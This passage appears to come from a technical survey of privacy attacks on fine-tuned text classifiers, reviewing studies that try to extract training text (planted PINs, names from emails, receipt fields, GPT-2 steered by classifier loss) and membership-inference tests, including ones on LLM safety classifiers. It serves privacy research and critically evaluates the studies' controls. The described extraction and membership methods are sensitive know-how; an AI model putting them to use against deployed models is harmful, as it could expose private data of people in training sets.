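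Elmahdy and Salem say in the 2024 workshop version that the two sources of proposals also gave similar results after the ranking by loss. The attacker therefore gained almost nothing from the weights and could have done about as well with only the classifier's label probabilities and a free copy of BERT. In *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*, Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022) restored the head on classifiers trained on real emails and blogs and likewise found no advantage over untouched BERT.

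The attack's reported improvement over the full search is also smaller than it looks. Elmahdy and Salem report that proposals reduce the number of candidates by a factor of up to 50 and give the true word a better final rank. But the lists appear to end at the true word. Public BERT's list for "towels" has 3,066 entries in every experiment, and its list for "move" has ten. A real attacker doesn't know the true word, so couldn't end the list there. A fixed list of the top 5,000 would have left out "1968" and "1974".

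A shorter list of candidate words improves a rank even if the classifier learns nothing new. For "film" on Yelp with five copies, the full search ranked the word 5,864th of 22,413, and the search of public BERT's list ranked it 1,183rd of 4,551. Both ranks are about 26% of the way down the list. Using BERT's proposals saves computation, but a full search for one missing word takes only a few minutes.

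### Could a better head read more?

The restored head's failure doesn't prove that the body lost the planted words, because the information could survive in a form that head can't use. The head was trained on vectors from the original body, and fine-tuning changes those vectors. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) found in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* that ordinary classifier training distorts the features a model learned from predicting masked words.

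In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) avoided this problem by training a new word-prediction head for each layer of each fine-tuned BERT model. They tested the models on fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Germany is ___". Fine-tuning always caused some forgetting, with losses of 53% for a question-answering model and 35% for one that ranked search results. But models also acquired new facts from their fine-tuning data. On their measure of this, training on masked words scored 26.5%, question answering 17.25% and ranking 16.5%.

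Training on a task other than word prediction can therefore leave new facts in the body, although word prediction leaves more. These were facts about the world, and BERT may have partly known some of them, so the result is weak evidence about random secrets. It still suggests a stronger attack than the one Elmahdy and Salem ran. They mention that an attacker could retrain the head on public text while keeping the body fixed, but they left the head unchanged. They could also have read the middle layers, where Wallat and colleagues found facts that the final layer did not reveal.

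### Conflicting labels and the limit of one word

The label scores revealed much more about the missing word when that word determined the label. Elmahdy and Salem planted "My social security number is" with five different endings: 1968, 1972, 1973, 1974 and 1977. In separate runs on Yelp, they gave the five sentences the same label, a different label each, or a mixture. They recovered the endings much better when the labels differed.

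This is the same mechanism as the supporting canaries of Elmahdy and colleagues, but here the near-copies differ by a single realistic word.

Several other changes had no clear effect. Joining two canaries with "and" roughly doubled the length of the text but barely changed the results. Moving the missing word to another position helped with some canaries and hurt with others.

All of these tests hid just one word, which Elmahdy and Salem call the attack's main limitation. They say the attack still beats the baseline when more words are missing, but they give no figures. In their social security canary, the hidden word "1968" is a single token in BERT's vocabulary. A real nine-digit number would take several tokens, and the attacker would have to recover all of them in the right order.

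### Comparing the weights before and after training

Most classifiers start from a public model, so an attacker can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to see what training changed. Neither study used this difference, but Morris and colleagues did, with GPT-2 models trained to output only a label. They calculated how training on each of many Wikipedia passages would move the original weights, then selected 1,000 passages whose combined effect would move them towards the fine-tuned weights.

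On a four-topic news task, a new model trained on these passages, with labels from the target model, reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. The weights therefore contain usable information about the training set as a whole. An attacker could in principle use the same comparison to find which candidate PIN best explains the change in the weights. However, Morris and colleagues did not try to recover any wording, and the passages they selected can teach a model the task even if none of them is a training text.

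## Attempts to recover real training text from classifiers

Real training text is harder to study than planted text, because an attack can produce a match without recovering anything from the classifier. An attack is very unlikely to guess a planted random PIN, but it could produce a complaint about the service that matches a one-star restaurant review in the training data simply because such complaints are common. The best way to check is to run the same attack on a model that never trained on the text. If the attack does as well there, the classifier's training on that text contributed nothing to the result.

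By this standard, no published attack appears to have recovered real training text word for word from a classifier that returns one label per text. The attacks that came closest targeted models that process every token of a scanned document. The best attack on a model trained to label tokens filled in only about 2% of the missing fields exactly, and the rate reached about 4% for models trained to predict masked words.

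### Names from emails and blogs

Diera and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to sort 6,000 Enron emails into seven folders, such as "logistics" and "resumes", and separately to sort 344,000 blog posts into 39 topics. They put the original word-prediction head back on each model and generated text by repeatedly adding a blank to the end and having the model fill it in. Each model generated 20,000 texts of up to 256 tokens. The prompts were 100 characters long and came either from random web pages or from emails and posts held out of training.

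They then searched the output for people, organisations, places and numbers from the training data. They found at most 9.3% of the Enron items, or about 2,500, and 6.2% of the blog items. The Enron figure came from the control, a BERT model that had not been trained on the emails, so its matches were not leaks. With the same prompts, the best fine-tuned model scored 0.2 percentage points lower. On the blogs, the best fine-tuned model beat the control by 0.5 points.

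Diera and colleagues explain most of the matches by noting that a model can write a name it never saw in training if the name is short and made of common word fragments. They had tried to remove easy cases by dropping every item that also occurs in BERT's pretraining text. Even so, BERT without fine-tuning produced 28% of the remaining Enron names in the category that includes cities and countries. People's names were much rarer in the output. The table shows the share of the remaining personal names that each model produced from web prompts, and each model's accuracy as a classifier.

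| Model | Enron names | Enron accuracy | Blog names | Blog accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fine-tuned | 4.1% | – | 3.4% | – |
| All layers fine-tuned | 2.3% | 86.8% | 4.1% | 51.7% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 4.3% | 86.0% | 2.9% | 49.6% |
| Last layer, with differential privacy | 0.8% | 68.3% | under 0.1% | 35.9% |

Fine-tuning all of BERT's layers lowered the rate at which it revealed names on Enron but raised it on the blogs. If fine-tuning made BERT reveal names, the rate should have risen on both datasets. The 0.7-point rise on the blogs is roughly 1,000 extra names, probably too many to be due to chance. The difference was larger with prompts from held-out blog posts, at 2.4 points across all types of item. These two blog results are the only ones in the study that hint at a leak.

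These results could have a cause other than memorization, though. A model trained on blogs may write more like a blogger and so use more of the names that bloggers use. The study doesn't count names that occur only in the held-out posts, which would test this. If fine-tuning raised that count too, the cause would be style rather than memorization.

The untouched BERT's score also changes how the differential privacy results should be read. The privacy budgets were ε = 9.79 for Enron and 7.38 for the blogs, and the noise lowered accuracy by 18 and 14 points compared with fine-tuning the same layer without it. With web prompts, the share of all items produced fell to 1.4% and 0.1%. Diera and colleagues credit differential privacy with reducing memorisation, but the untouched BERT scored 9.3% without being trained on the emails, so most of the fall to 1.4% must have another cause. The noise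 probably damaged BERT's ability to generate text. Diera and colleagues report that the private models' text was much less coherent and varied, and a model that produces incoherent text produces few names of any kind.

The control could miss a few memorised names because it compares totals, and two models can produce equal numbers of names without producing the same ones. Ordinary fine-tuning also makes BERT worse at predicting words, so a model might gain some names from memory while losing others that it used to guess. A more sensitive test would be to look for individual names that the fine-tuned model writes far more often than the untouched one.

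The attack also ignores the label scores, where the planted-text experiments found most of the leakage. The result is good evidence that a fine-tuned BERT does not readily generate names from its training data, but weaker evidence that it retains none of them. Even if the model did generate a real name, it would be of little use to an attacker, because nothing would mark it as real among millions of generated tokens.

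An earlier study, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), ran into the same problem with medical records. Lehman, Jain and colleagues trained BERT on hospital notes containing invented patient names and tried to recover which patient had which condition. The model was trained to fill in masked words rather than to classify text, which should have made recovery easier. But their attack did worse than ranking the conditions by how common they were. When they generated text instead, a standard BERT that had never seen the notes produced a larger share of the patients' names than the trained model did. They called the generation results inconclusive, since the attack may have failed because BERT is bad at generating text rather than because the model had not memorized the names.

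### Steering another model with the classifier's loss

BERT generates text poorly, so an attacker can have a generative model write the text and use the classifier only to guide it. *Text Revealer* (Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar, 2022) does this with GPT-2. The attacker has the classifier's weights and knows what kind of text the classifier was trained on, but has none of the training texts.

The attacker first collects public texts of the same kind and picks out common phrases to use as openings, such as "if i could give this place 0 star". The next step is to fine-tune GPT-2 on the public texts and have it continue each opening. As GPT-2 writes, the attacker adjusts its hidden state H, the internal numbers from which it predicts the next token. The adjustment ΔH is chosen to minimise

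−log pₐ(G(H + ΔH))

where G(H + ΔH) is the generated text and pₐ is the classifier's probability for the target label a. In other words, the attacker steers GPT-2 towards text that the classifier confidently assigns to that label.

Zhang and colleagues reason that the loss is small when the input resembles the training data. As in any model inversion, the loss is also small for other text that fits the label, so minimising it is at least as likely to produce typical text as training text.

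They tested the attack on short sentences labelled with one of six emotions and on Yelp reviews with one to five stars. They trained the target classifiers on a random 20% of each dataset, which served as the private data, and gave the attacker the other 80% as public text. The "recovery rate" is the percentage of tokens in the private data that the attack recovered, excluding punctuation and very common words. The "attack accuracy" is the percentage of generated texts that a separate classifier assigned to the target label. The table shows the results for BERT.

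| Method | Emotion: recovery | Emotion: accuracy | Yelp: recovery | Yelp: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting word vectors directly | 34.3% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-2 without the classifier | 59.4% | 73.7% | 73.2% | 22.2% |
| Text Revealer | 67.8% | 85.5% | 84.3% | 34.2% |

The 84% recovery rate measures how much vocabulary the output shares with the private reviews. GPT-2 reached 73% on Yelp without using the classifier, because restaurant reviews tend to use the same words. The first method reached 76% with strings of words that Zhang and colleagues describe as not meaningful, so a high rate on this measure can't show that anyone recovered a review.

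Steering with the classifier raised recovery by 8 points on the emotion data and 11 on Yelp, but it may have done so only by favouring words associated with the label, such as "grateful" for joy. Attack accuracy can't rule this out, because it measures whether a text belongs to the right class, not whether it was in the training set.

That accuracy also depended heavily on the openings. An opening about zero stars, for example, largely reveals the rating before GPT-2 generates any text. When the attacker kept only the first 30% of each opening phrase, accuracy on Yelp fell from 34.2% to 17.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five ratings, while the recovery rate barely changed.

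The published examples are also paraphrases at best. For the private sentence "i feel blessed amazed and yes very excited", the attack produced "i feel blessed and grateful for the amazing new life". Zhang and colleagues matched each generated text to the private sentence that shared the longest sequence of words with it. In a large collection of sentences about feelings, almost any new sentence about feeling blessed will closely resemble an existing one. The researchers don't report how often the attack reproduced a whole text exactly.

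The paper cites BERT's accuracy of 95% on the private Yelp reviews and 64% on the public ones as evidence of memorisation. This gap indicates that the classifier memorised labels, by about 0.31 on average on Feldman's measure, but not that it retained any of the reviews' wording.

They also conclude that larger classifiers memorise more, because recovery from BERT was higher than from the smaller TinyBERT, by 0.4 points on the emotion data and 1.1 on Yelp. Two runs of GPT-2 without any classifier differed by 1.8 and 1.3 points through chance alone, so the experiment cannot show whether size affects memorisation.

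The missing control would be easy to run. The attacker could steer GPT-2 with a second classifier, trained on different reviews, and measure recovery against the same private texts. Higher recovery with the first classifier would be evidence that its particular training texts mattered. The attacker could also compare the generated texts with held-out reviews that neither GPT-2 nor the classifier had seen, which would show how much overlap to expect from reviews in general.

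A later paper, *Privacy Evaluation Benchmarks for NLP Models*, found much weaker steering. It tested two inversion attacks on BERT classifiers, one of them modelled on Text Revealer. They produced text with the target label 28% to 30% of the time on news with four topics, where guessing would give 25%, and 53% to 54% of the time on reviews with two labels, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark also has something close to the missing control, an attack on a copy of the classifier trained on other texts with the original's scores as labels. The success rate fell from 28% to 24% on news and from 54% to 50% on reviews. That might be because the copy was not trained on the private texts, but the original rates were so close to chance that they had little room to fall. Keeping only the generated texts that a membership test classified as training data raised the rate on reviews by one or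 two percentage points and left it unchanged on news.

### Missing fields in scanned documents

The attack by Dentan and colleagues is the most convincing of these attempts because they count exact matches and compare them with what an attacker could guess from other documents. They attack models that companies use to pull information out of forms and receipts. Such a model reads a scanned page and marks which tokens belong to which field, for example by tagging each token as the beginning of a date, the inside of a date or neither.

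The attacker has a training document with one field blanked out, as if redacted before sharing, and knows the labels and the number of missing tokens. As in the search by Elmahdy and colleagues, the attacker fills in the tokens from left to right, guided by the target model's loss. For each token, a public model trained on other documents from the same collection shortlists 128 candidates, and its scores also affect the choice. In the stronger version, the attacker makes eight attempts at each field, keeps the most plausible one, and ranks the fields by confidence to judge which answers to trust.

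In the best reported results, the attacker exactly recovered 4.1% of all fields and 22.5% of the 5% it was most confident about. Using the public model alone, it recovered 0.8% and 2.5%, respectively. However, both of the best results come from models that Dentan and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict masked words, which is what the attacker wants a model to do. They included this task only for comparison and describe it as unrealistic.

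The models trained to extract information leaked less. The best attack on one of them recovered 2.0% of all fields, or about 16 of 791. The attacker got six of its 40 most confident guesses exactly right (15%), compared with one for the public model. Correct answers across the study include the names "m. a. peterson" and "restaurant jiawei jiawei house".

Six correct fields out of 40 is the best of 20 results for extraction models built on LayoutLM, the main architecture tested. In 17 of the 20, the attacker got at most one of the most trusted fields right. Even without considering the other 19 results, a difference as large as six against one would occur by chance about one time in 20 if the two methods were equally good. The best result also came from an unusual form of labelling, in which the model learns to link each token to the one before it in the same field. With ordinary tags, the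 attack recovered up to 1.9% of all fields but never more than one of the most trusted 5%.

Measures that give partial credit provide stronger evidence that the target model helps the attack. Dentan and colleagues averaged the attack's improvement over the public model across exact matches and three measures of how close a wrong answer is. For extraction models, the average improvement was 22% on receipts and 4% on forms. These models were also much more accurate on receipts, so they contained more information for the attack to use.

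It is less certain that the help came from memory of the particular document. A model trained on receipts learns what dates, totals and company names look like, and this general knowledge would help an attacker choose among candidates even for a receipt the model had never seen. The public model doesn't get the field's label, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of memory. A fairer comparison would use a second extraction model trained only on the attacker's documents.

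The way the attack changes during training provides some evidence of memorization. Against one model, the attack began to beat the public model after 12 passes through the data, long before the validation loss reached its minimum at pass 60. It kept improving even after the model's accuracy on new documents had started to fall, which suggests memory of the training set because general knowledge should not keep growing at that point. But that model predicted masked words, so the pattern may not hold for one that only assigns labels.

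Leakage also depended on the model's inputs. Replacing LayoutLM, which uses the position of each word on the page, with an ordinary BERT cut the average improvement on tagged receipts from 25% to 15%. This suggests that page layout adds to the leak, but also that a text-only model can leak when every token has a label. Adding an image of the page greatly helped attacks on masked-word models but hindered attacks on extraction models. In ten pairs of LayoutLM models that differed only in whether they used images, the one without images always leaked at least as large a share of exact fields.

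The attack also depended heavily on the attacker's own documents. Removing restaurant receipts, about a tenth of the collection, from the public model's training data made little difference. Removing all receipts from 2018, about half of the collection, weakened the attack because the public model no longer proposed the right dates. The attack had almost no advantage when the public model was trained on forms instead of receipts.

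Dentan and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to document classification, but they did not test this. The loss of a model that labels tokens has a term for each missing token, as with the word tags in the experiments by Parikh and colleagues, but a classifier with one label per text has no such terms. The 2% is therefore probably higher than what this attack could recover from an ordinary text classifier.

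### Substitutes for the training set and descriptions of its labels

Two recent methods avoid the problem of proving recovery because they don't aim for the original wording. Morris and colleagues look for public text that can stand in for the training set, and *Label Forensics* tries to work out what a classifier's labels mean. Both have practical uses, but they also show that some measures of "recovery" can be misleading.

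Morris and colleagues' method selects Wikipedia passages that would move a model's original weights towards the fine-tuned ones. On a four-topic news task, training on the selected passages gave nearly the same accuracy as training on the real data. The method did less well on two other tasks. On an encyclopedia task with 14 classes, accuracy was 60% with the selected passages, 40% with random passages and 88% with the real data. On film reviews, it was 64% with the selected passages, 55% with random passages and 81% with the real data.

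The selected passages were useful even though they did not closely resemble the training texts. On the news task, their vocabulary overlap with the training set was 85%, compared with 82% for random Wikipedia passages. Chance accounts for nearly all of this overlap, which is the same kind of measure as Text Revealer's recovery rate. Morris and colleagues also measured the distance in meaning between the two sets of texts. Selection reduced it from 1.11 to 1.07, while replacing the selected passages with real training examples reduced it to 0.685.

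They also mixed real training texts into the public pool, at shares from about 10% to 90%. As the share rose, the selected set became more useful and more similar to the training data, and they suggest that an attacker might be able to locate leaked training data this way. Some improvement was inevitable, because a pool with more real texts gives any method more of them to pick. It would be more informative to know whether real texts made up a larger share of the selection than of the pool. If they did, the method could work as a membership test, though the attacker would already need to have the texts.

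The method in *Label Forensics* needs only hard labels. The investigator has a language model write sentences around words from a dictionary database and keeps those that the classifier assigns a chosen label. A second model rewrites each sentence with increasing random variation, which shows how far its meaning can drift before the label changes. The investigator selects sentences that are stable under this variation and distinct from the other labels, then asks a language model to describe briefly what they have in common.

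Across five classifiers, new sentences generated in this way got the intended label 92% of the time on average, even though the method is not meant to recover training text and the investigator has none to start from. Text Revealer's attack accuracy on the emotion data was lower, at 85.5%, although the comparison is loose because a separate classifier judged its output. An attack can therefore produce text with the intended label most of the time without recovering any training text.

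The descriptions were good for labels with a simple meaning and poor for others. The method described "joy" as "joy, cheerfulness", but described the label for attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards as "fulfillment, prerequisites". In a case study, it identified the two labels of an undocumented classifier from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as negative and positive sentiment. An investigator could learn from this what the classifier does, and perhaps what kind of data its developer used, but could not recover any real training text.

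## Membership tests that compare training objectives, outputs and model sizes

Extraction attempts differ in their models, data and assumptions about the attacker, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training objective. Membership tests allow a fairer comparison because an attacker can run the same test on any model that returns label probabilities. However, they assess only whether a text was in the training data, not whether an attacker can recover its wording.

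### Four objectives on the same datasets

Makroo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on nine public datasets of reviews, news and social media posts. They trained a discriminative classifier, an autoregressive model that reads the label and then predicts the text, a masked model that fills in blanks, and a diffusion model that learns to restore texts and labels after noise has replaced their tokens with blanks. Every model started from random weights, so pretraining could not affect the results. (The figures here come from their 2025 preprint. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026.)

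The simplest attacks use one number per text: the highest label probability, the entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the labels), or the loss on the true label. The strongest attack trains a set of small decision trees on all the label probabilities and the true label, using texts whose membership the attacker already knows. The table shows the average AUROC across datasets.

| Attack | Discriminative | Autoregressive | Diffusion | Masked |
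|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Loss on the true label | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Decision trees | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The autoregressive model leaked the most under every attack, although its results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.13 under the strongest attack. The masked model also learned to predict text but leaked slightly less than the discriminative classifier, so learning to predict text does not always make label probabilities more revealing.

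The training schedules also differed. Makroo and colleagues trained the discriminative classifiers for 30 passes through the data, the masked models for 200, and the autoregressive models for up to 100. The diffusion models trained for 200,000 steps of 64 examples each, or about 1,850 passes through the smallest dataset and 107 through the largest. Extra passes usually increase leakage, so the schedule may account for some of the difference between the diffusion and discriminative models. It can't explain the whole ranking, since the masked models leaked least despite their 200 passes.

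The autoregressive result needs an explanation, because softmax removes log P(x) from the label probabilities. The model may memorise a text together with the label in front of it. Suppose that training on a 30-token review labelled "positive" raises the log-probability of each token by 0.1, but only when "positive" comes first. The score for "positive" then rises by 3 relative to the other labels. Softmax does not remove this difference, so the odds of "positive" are multiplied by about 20. Makroo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

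Exposing logits helped the attacker most against the diffusion model. Averaged over three model sizes, the decision-tree attack scored 0.98 with logits and 0.76 with probabilities. Makroo and colleagues report that logits leaked more than probabilities for every type of model, but in their averages the attack on the discriminative classifier scored 0.61 with logits and 0.62 with probabilities. The two averages may cover different runs, so the benefit of logits against a discriminative classifier is uncertain and probably small. In another set of averages, grouped by the amount of training data, logits raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.09.

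### Moving the label to the end

A generative model can also process the text first and predict the label last. Makroo and colleagues trained such models and tested two ways of using them. The usual way runs the text through the model once and takes the label probabilities at the end, which gives P(y | x). The other way appends each possible label in turn and scores the whole sequence, which gives log P(x) + log P(y | x).

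| Model and method | Loss attack | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Label first, whole sequence scored | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Label last, label probabilities only | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Label last, whole sequence scored | 0.57 | 0.95 |

(The label-first average of 0.77 is lower than the 0.81 in the earlier table. Makroo and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

Scoring the whole sequence instead of the label raised the AUROC from 0.55, close to chance, to 0.95. The loss attack barely improved, probably because it uses probabilities taken after softmax, which again removes log P(x).

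Makroo and colleagues also measured how differently each model scored training and test texts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions. The label-last model had a larger divergence than the label-first model on all five datasets they report. On AG News, a collection of news articles, the divergence was 0.62 for the label-last model and 0.24 for the label-first model. The label-last model had therefore memorised more about its training texts, even though its label probabilities revealed almost nothing about membership.

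A model can therefore score low on a membership test because its output reveals little, even if its weights store training text. If a label-last model trained on the PIN sentence returned only label probabilities, an audit of those probabilities might find nothing, but anyone with the weights could have the model generate the digits. An ordinary discriminative classifier can't generate text like this, so the result is not evidence that it stores text in the same way.

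### Model size, training data and rare classes

Larger autoregressive models leaked more, but larger discriminative models did not. Makroo and colleagues compared models with 1, 6 and 12 layers, or roughly 3 million to 120 million weights. When the decision-tree attack used logits, its AUROC against the autoregressive model rose from 0.54 at one layer to 0.84 at twelve. Against the discriminative classifier, it fell from 0.62 to 0.60, a change well within the variation between datasets. The attack's AUROC against the diffusion model was above 0.95 at every size, and the masked model stayed the least exposed.

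The smallest autoregressive model was also a poor classifier, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed and false detections) of 0.32, compared with 0.54 for the largest. Leakage may therefore have risen with size partly because the smallest model had learned very little, while the largest had learned its task. The experiment still gives no reason to assume that a larger discriminative classifier leaks more.

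The amount of training data had an irregular effect. The average AUROC with logits was 0.65 for 128 training examples, 0.60 for 256, 0.61 for 1,024 and 0.69 for the full datasets. Makroo and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, which limits overfitting on small datasets and so hides the expected trend. When they trained on AG News for 20 passes without early stopping, leakage fell as the dataset grew. But they describe the main experiments inconsistently. According to the main text, all models used early stopping, while according to the appendix, the discriminative classifiers trained for a fixed 30 passes without it. If the appendix is correct, early stopping can't explain an irregular trend in those classifiers.

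They also compared the largest and smallest classes in three unbalanced datasets. In one, a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, the smallest class had 6% of the training examples and the largest had 78%. Leakage differed markedly between the two classes for the discriminative and masked models, and less for the autoregressive and diffusion models. An average over all classes can therefore misrepresent the risk to people in a small class.

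### Classifiers built from pretrained models

Shejwalkar, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against NLP Classification Models*, tested whether text classifiers leak information about single texts and about users. The user-level attacks were more effective. An attacker with many texts by one person can combine signals that are too weak to use individually. According to a published summary of the paper, the risk also rose with the number of classes. That would fit the planted-text results, where leakage was clearer on Reddit, with 100 labels, than on Yelp, with five. Most developers start from a pretrained model, which may also change how much a classifier leaks.

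In *SoK: Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks*, Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024) studied what makes a fine-tuned classifier reveal which texts it was trained on. They simulated an audit by the model's owner, who can train the attack on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. The table shows their results for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on film reviews and on tweets labelled as hateful or not.

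| Version of RoBERTa | Trained weights | Reviews: AUROC | Reviews: accuracy | Tweets: AUROC | Tweets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 125 million | 0.63 | 89.3% | 0.80 | 79.1% |
| Distilled, with half the layers | 83 million | 0.67 | 86.1% | 0.74 | 78.2% |
| LoRA | 1.5 million | 0.58 | 88.2% | 0.58 | 79.8% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 125 million | 0.53 | 87.1% | 0.54 | 72.4% |

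The smaller, distilled model leaked more on the reviews and less on the tweets. LoRA reduced leakage on both datasets with little effect on accuracy. It trains few weights but keeps the full-sized network, so the number of trainable weights may matter more than model size. Flan-T5 had about twice as many weights as RoBERTa but leaked less, with an AUROC of 0.53 on the reviews and 0.58 on the tweets.

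Leakage also rose with more passes through the data, although in some cases it levelled off after about six. It fell when Amit and colleagues used larger batches, which average the gradients of more examples before each change to the weights. They adjusted the learning rate to keep accuracy about the same, so the drop in leakage was not simply due to worse classifiers. Leakage also tended to fall as the fine-tuning set grew for RoBERTa, but there was no such trend for Flan-T5.

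An AUROC of 0.80 averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that accept too many non-members to be useful. When Amit and colleagues allowed the attack to accept only 1% of non-members, it found 2.6% of the members among the tweets and 1.2% among the reviews, compared with the 1% that random guessing would find. The attack ranked members somewhat above non-members on average but could confidently identify very few members.

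### Safety classifiers with up to 12 billion weights

In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models. They fine-tuned four chat models to label text as safe or unsafe, as the filters on commercial chatbots do. The training data for such filters may include conversations about self-harm or mental illness, so the mere fact that a conversation was in the data can be sensitive.

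Their main attack compares the target with a reference model of the same kind, trained on different examples. The score is

log P_target(y | x) − log P_reference(y | x)

If the target gives the true label a probability of 0.99 and the reference gives it 0.98, the text is easy for both models, and the score is only 0.01. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.40, the score is 0.81, which suggests that the target was trained on the text. A test based on the target's loss alone would rate the easy text as more likely to be a member.

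The next table shows the AUROC for classifiers trained on 2,000 single prompts. All but the last model belong to Meta's Llama family.

| Model | Full fine-tuning: loss | Full fine-tuning: reference | LoRA: loss | LoRA: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
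| Gemma, 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The choice of attack affected measured leakage more than an eightfold increase in size within the Llama family. With LoRA, the loss test detected almost no leakage, but the reference test detected some in every model. Gemma leaked the least, but this doesn't show that larger models are safer, because Gemma comes from a different family and Hughes and colleagues used smaller learning rates for larger models. Gemma's rate was a quarter of that used for the two smallest Llama models. The 1-billion and 3-billion models had the same learning rate, and they leaked equally with full fine-tuning.

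On long conversations, the same reference test scored close to chance on the fully fine-tuned Llama models (0.51 to 0.52) and somewhat higher on those trained with LoRA (0.57 to 0.59), so LoRA is not always safer than full fine-tuning. The low scores may be another case of saturation. The safe and unsafe conversations came from different collections, so the classifiers may have easily told them apart without memorising anything.

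Hughes and colleagues then restricted the attack to texts that were hardest for a separate classifier, trained on neither set, to label correctly. On posts from a forum about depression, this raised the AUROC of the reference test from between 0.61 and 0.65 to 0.87. The 0.87 is a rough estimate because they selected only 20 examples per label, but leakage was also highest for the tenth of examples with the lowest confidence in all four models they tested on safety data.

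Feldman's account of label memorisation predicts this pattern. The reference test approximates his measure by comparing one model trained on the example with one trained without it. The hardest examples include ambiguous and perhaps mislabelled texts, whose labels a classifier can learn only by memorising them. A strong signal on these texts shows that the classifier has memorised their labels, perhaps by associating them with only a few distinctive words.

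Repeating training texts made membership easier to detect for hard examples but not for the rest. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, the average AUROC for hard examples rose by 0.11 with two copies of each training text and by 0.14 with four. For other examples it stayed between 0.50 and 0.59. Adding paraphrases instead of exact copies lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.10.

### When the service returns only a label

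A service can make these attacks harder by adding noise to its scores. Hughes and colleagues found that enough noise cut the AUROC for hard examples from 0.87 to 0.70 in the smallest Llama model. A service can also hide the scores and return only hard labels, but these still reveal something about membership.

The simplest test that uses only labels is to call a text a member if the classifier labels it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

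1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

The gap attack classes an example as training data if the model labels it correctly. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) use it as a baseline in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*. The BERT classifier attacked by Elmahdy and colleagues had an accuracy of 47.7% on its training data and 42.9% on unseen data, so the gap attack would be right 52.4% of the time on an equal mix of the two. For the Yelp classifier in *Text Revealer*, with accuracies of 95% and 64%, it would be right 65.5% of the time.

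An attacker who sees only the predicted label can change the input until the label flips. A classifier tends to be more confident about its training examples, and more confident predictions usually survive larger changes. For a linear classifier with two labels, weight vector w and constant b, the confidence depends only on w·x + b, and the distance from x to the boundary between labels is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. An attacker who knows the label and measures this distance therefore learns as much as from the confidence score, apart from a constant scale. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports that members lie further from the boundary than non-members do.

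Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary in two ways. One method starts from an input with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the original. The other adds random noise many times and counts how often the label stays the same. On images, the boundary method did at least as well as an attack using the full confidence scores. On tables of personal data, the noise method used 10,000 queries and came within four percentage points of the score-based attack. Both methods also worked against defences that distort the scores but leave the labels unchanged.

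They suggest that the approach could work on text but did not test it. An attacker could replace or delete words and count how many changes it takes to flip the label. This would be a much coarser measure than distance in an image, because text changes a whole word at a time. In the PIN sentence, the label might stay "banking" whatever the digits are and flip as soon as "pin" is removed, so every code would be the same distance from the boundary.

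The number of queries would also be a problem. At 10,000 queries per candidate, testing all 10,000 PINs would take 100 million queries, or about 12 days at 100 a second. Li, Li and colleagues aim to reduce the number of queries in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*. Fewer queries would shorten the search but wouldn't help if the labels behaved identically for every PIN.

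### From a membership test to a missing text

Membership tests could help with extraction by ranking candidate texts, but the results above may not carry over to that use. Experiments usually mix members and non-members in equal numbers, while almost every candidate in a search is a non-member. Hughes and colleagues say in their abstract that an attacker could "recover" 19% of the conversations flagged for user distress at a 5% false-positive rate, but the attacker already has the conversations and is only confirming their membership. At these rates, about 79% of the texts the test accepts will be members if half of the candidates are, but only about 4% if one in a hundred is.

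Wrong candidates in an extraction search may also be much harder to reject than the non-members in these studies. The studies measure whether a test can distinguish a training text from a different text of the same general kind, but an attacker looking for a PIN has to distinguish "my pin code is 4271" from "my pin code is 4272". A classifier that had learned to recognise the sentence by "42" alone could do well on the usual test and still treat both as members. To measure how useful a membership test is for extraction, researchers would need to run it on near-copies of each training text, as the canary experiments do.

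The attacker also needs a source of candidate texts. In the attack by Carlini and colleagues, GPT-2 generated the candidates, but a classifier can't generate text. The attacker can list every possible PIN, but candidates for an email or a review have to come from another model or from what the attacker already knows. If the true text is not among the candidates, even a perfect membership test can only reject them all.

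## Language models fine-tuned to write the label

Many current classifiers are language models fine-tuned to write the label. The developer trains a chat model to reply to each text with a label such as "banking" or "travel". The model can still predict words, so it can generate candidate texts itself. For example, an attacker can type "my pin code is" and read what comes next.

A service can block this by putting every query into its own template and returning only valid labels. The attacker then sees only labels or label scores, as with an ordinary classifier. Anyone who has the weights can ignore the restriction.

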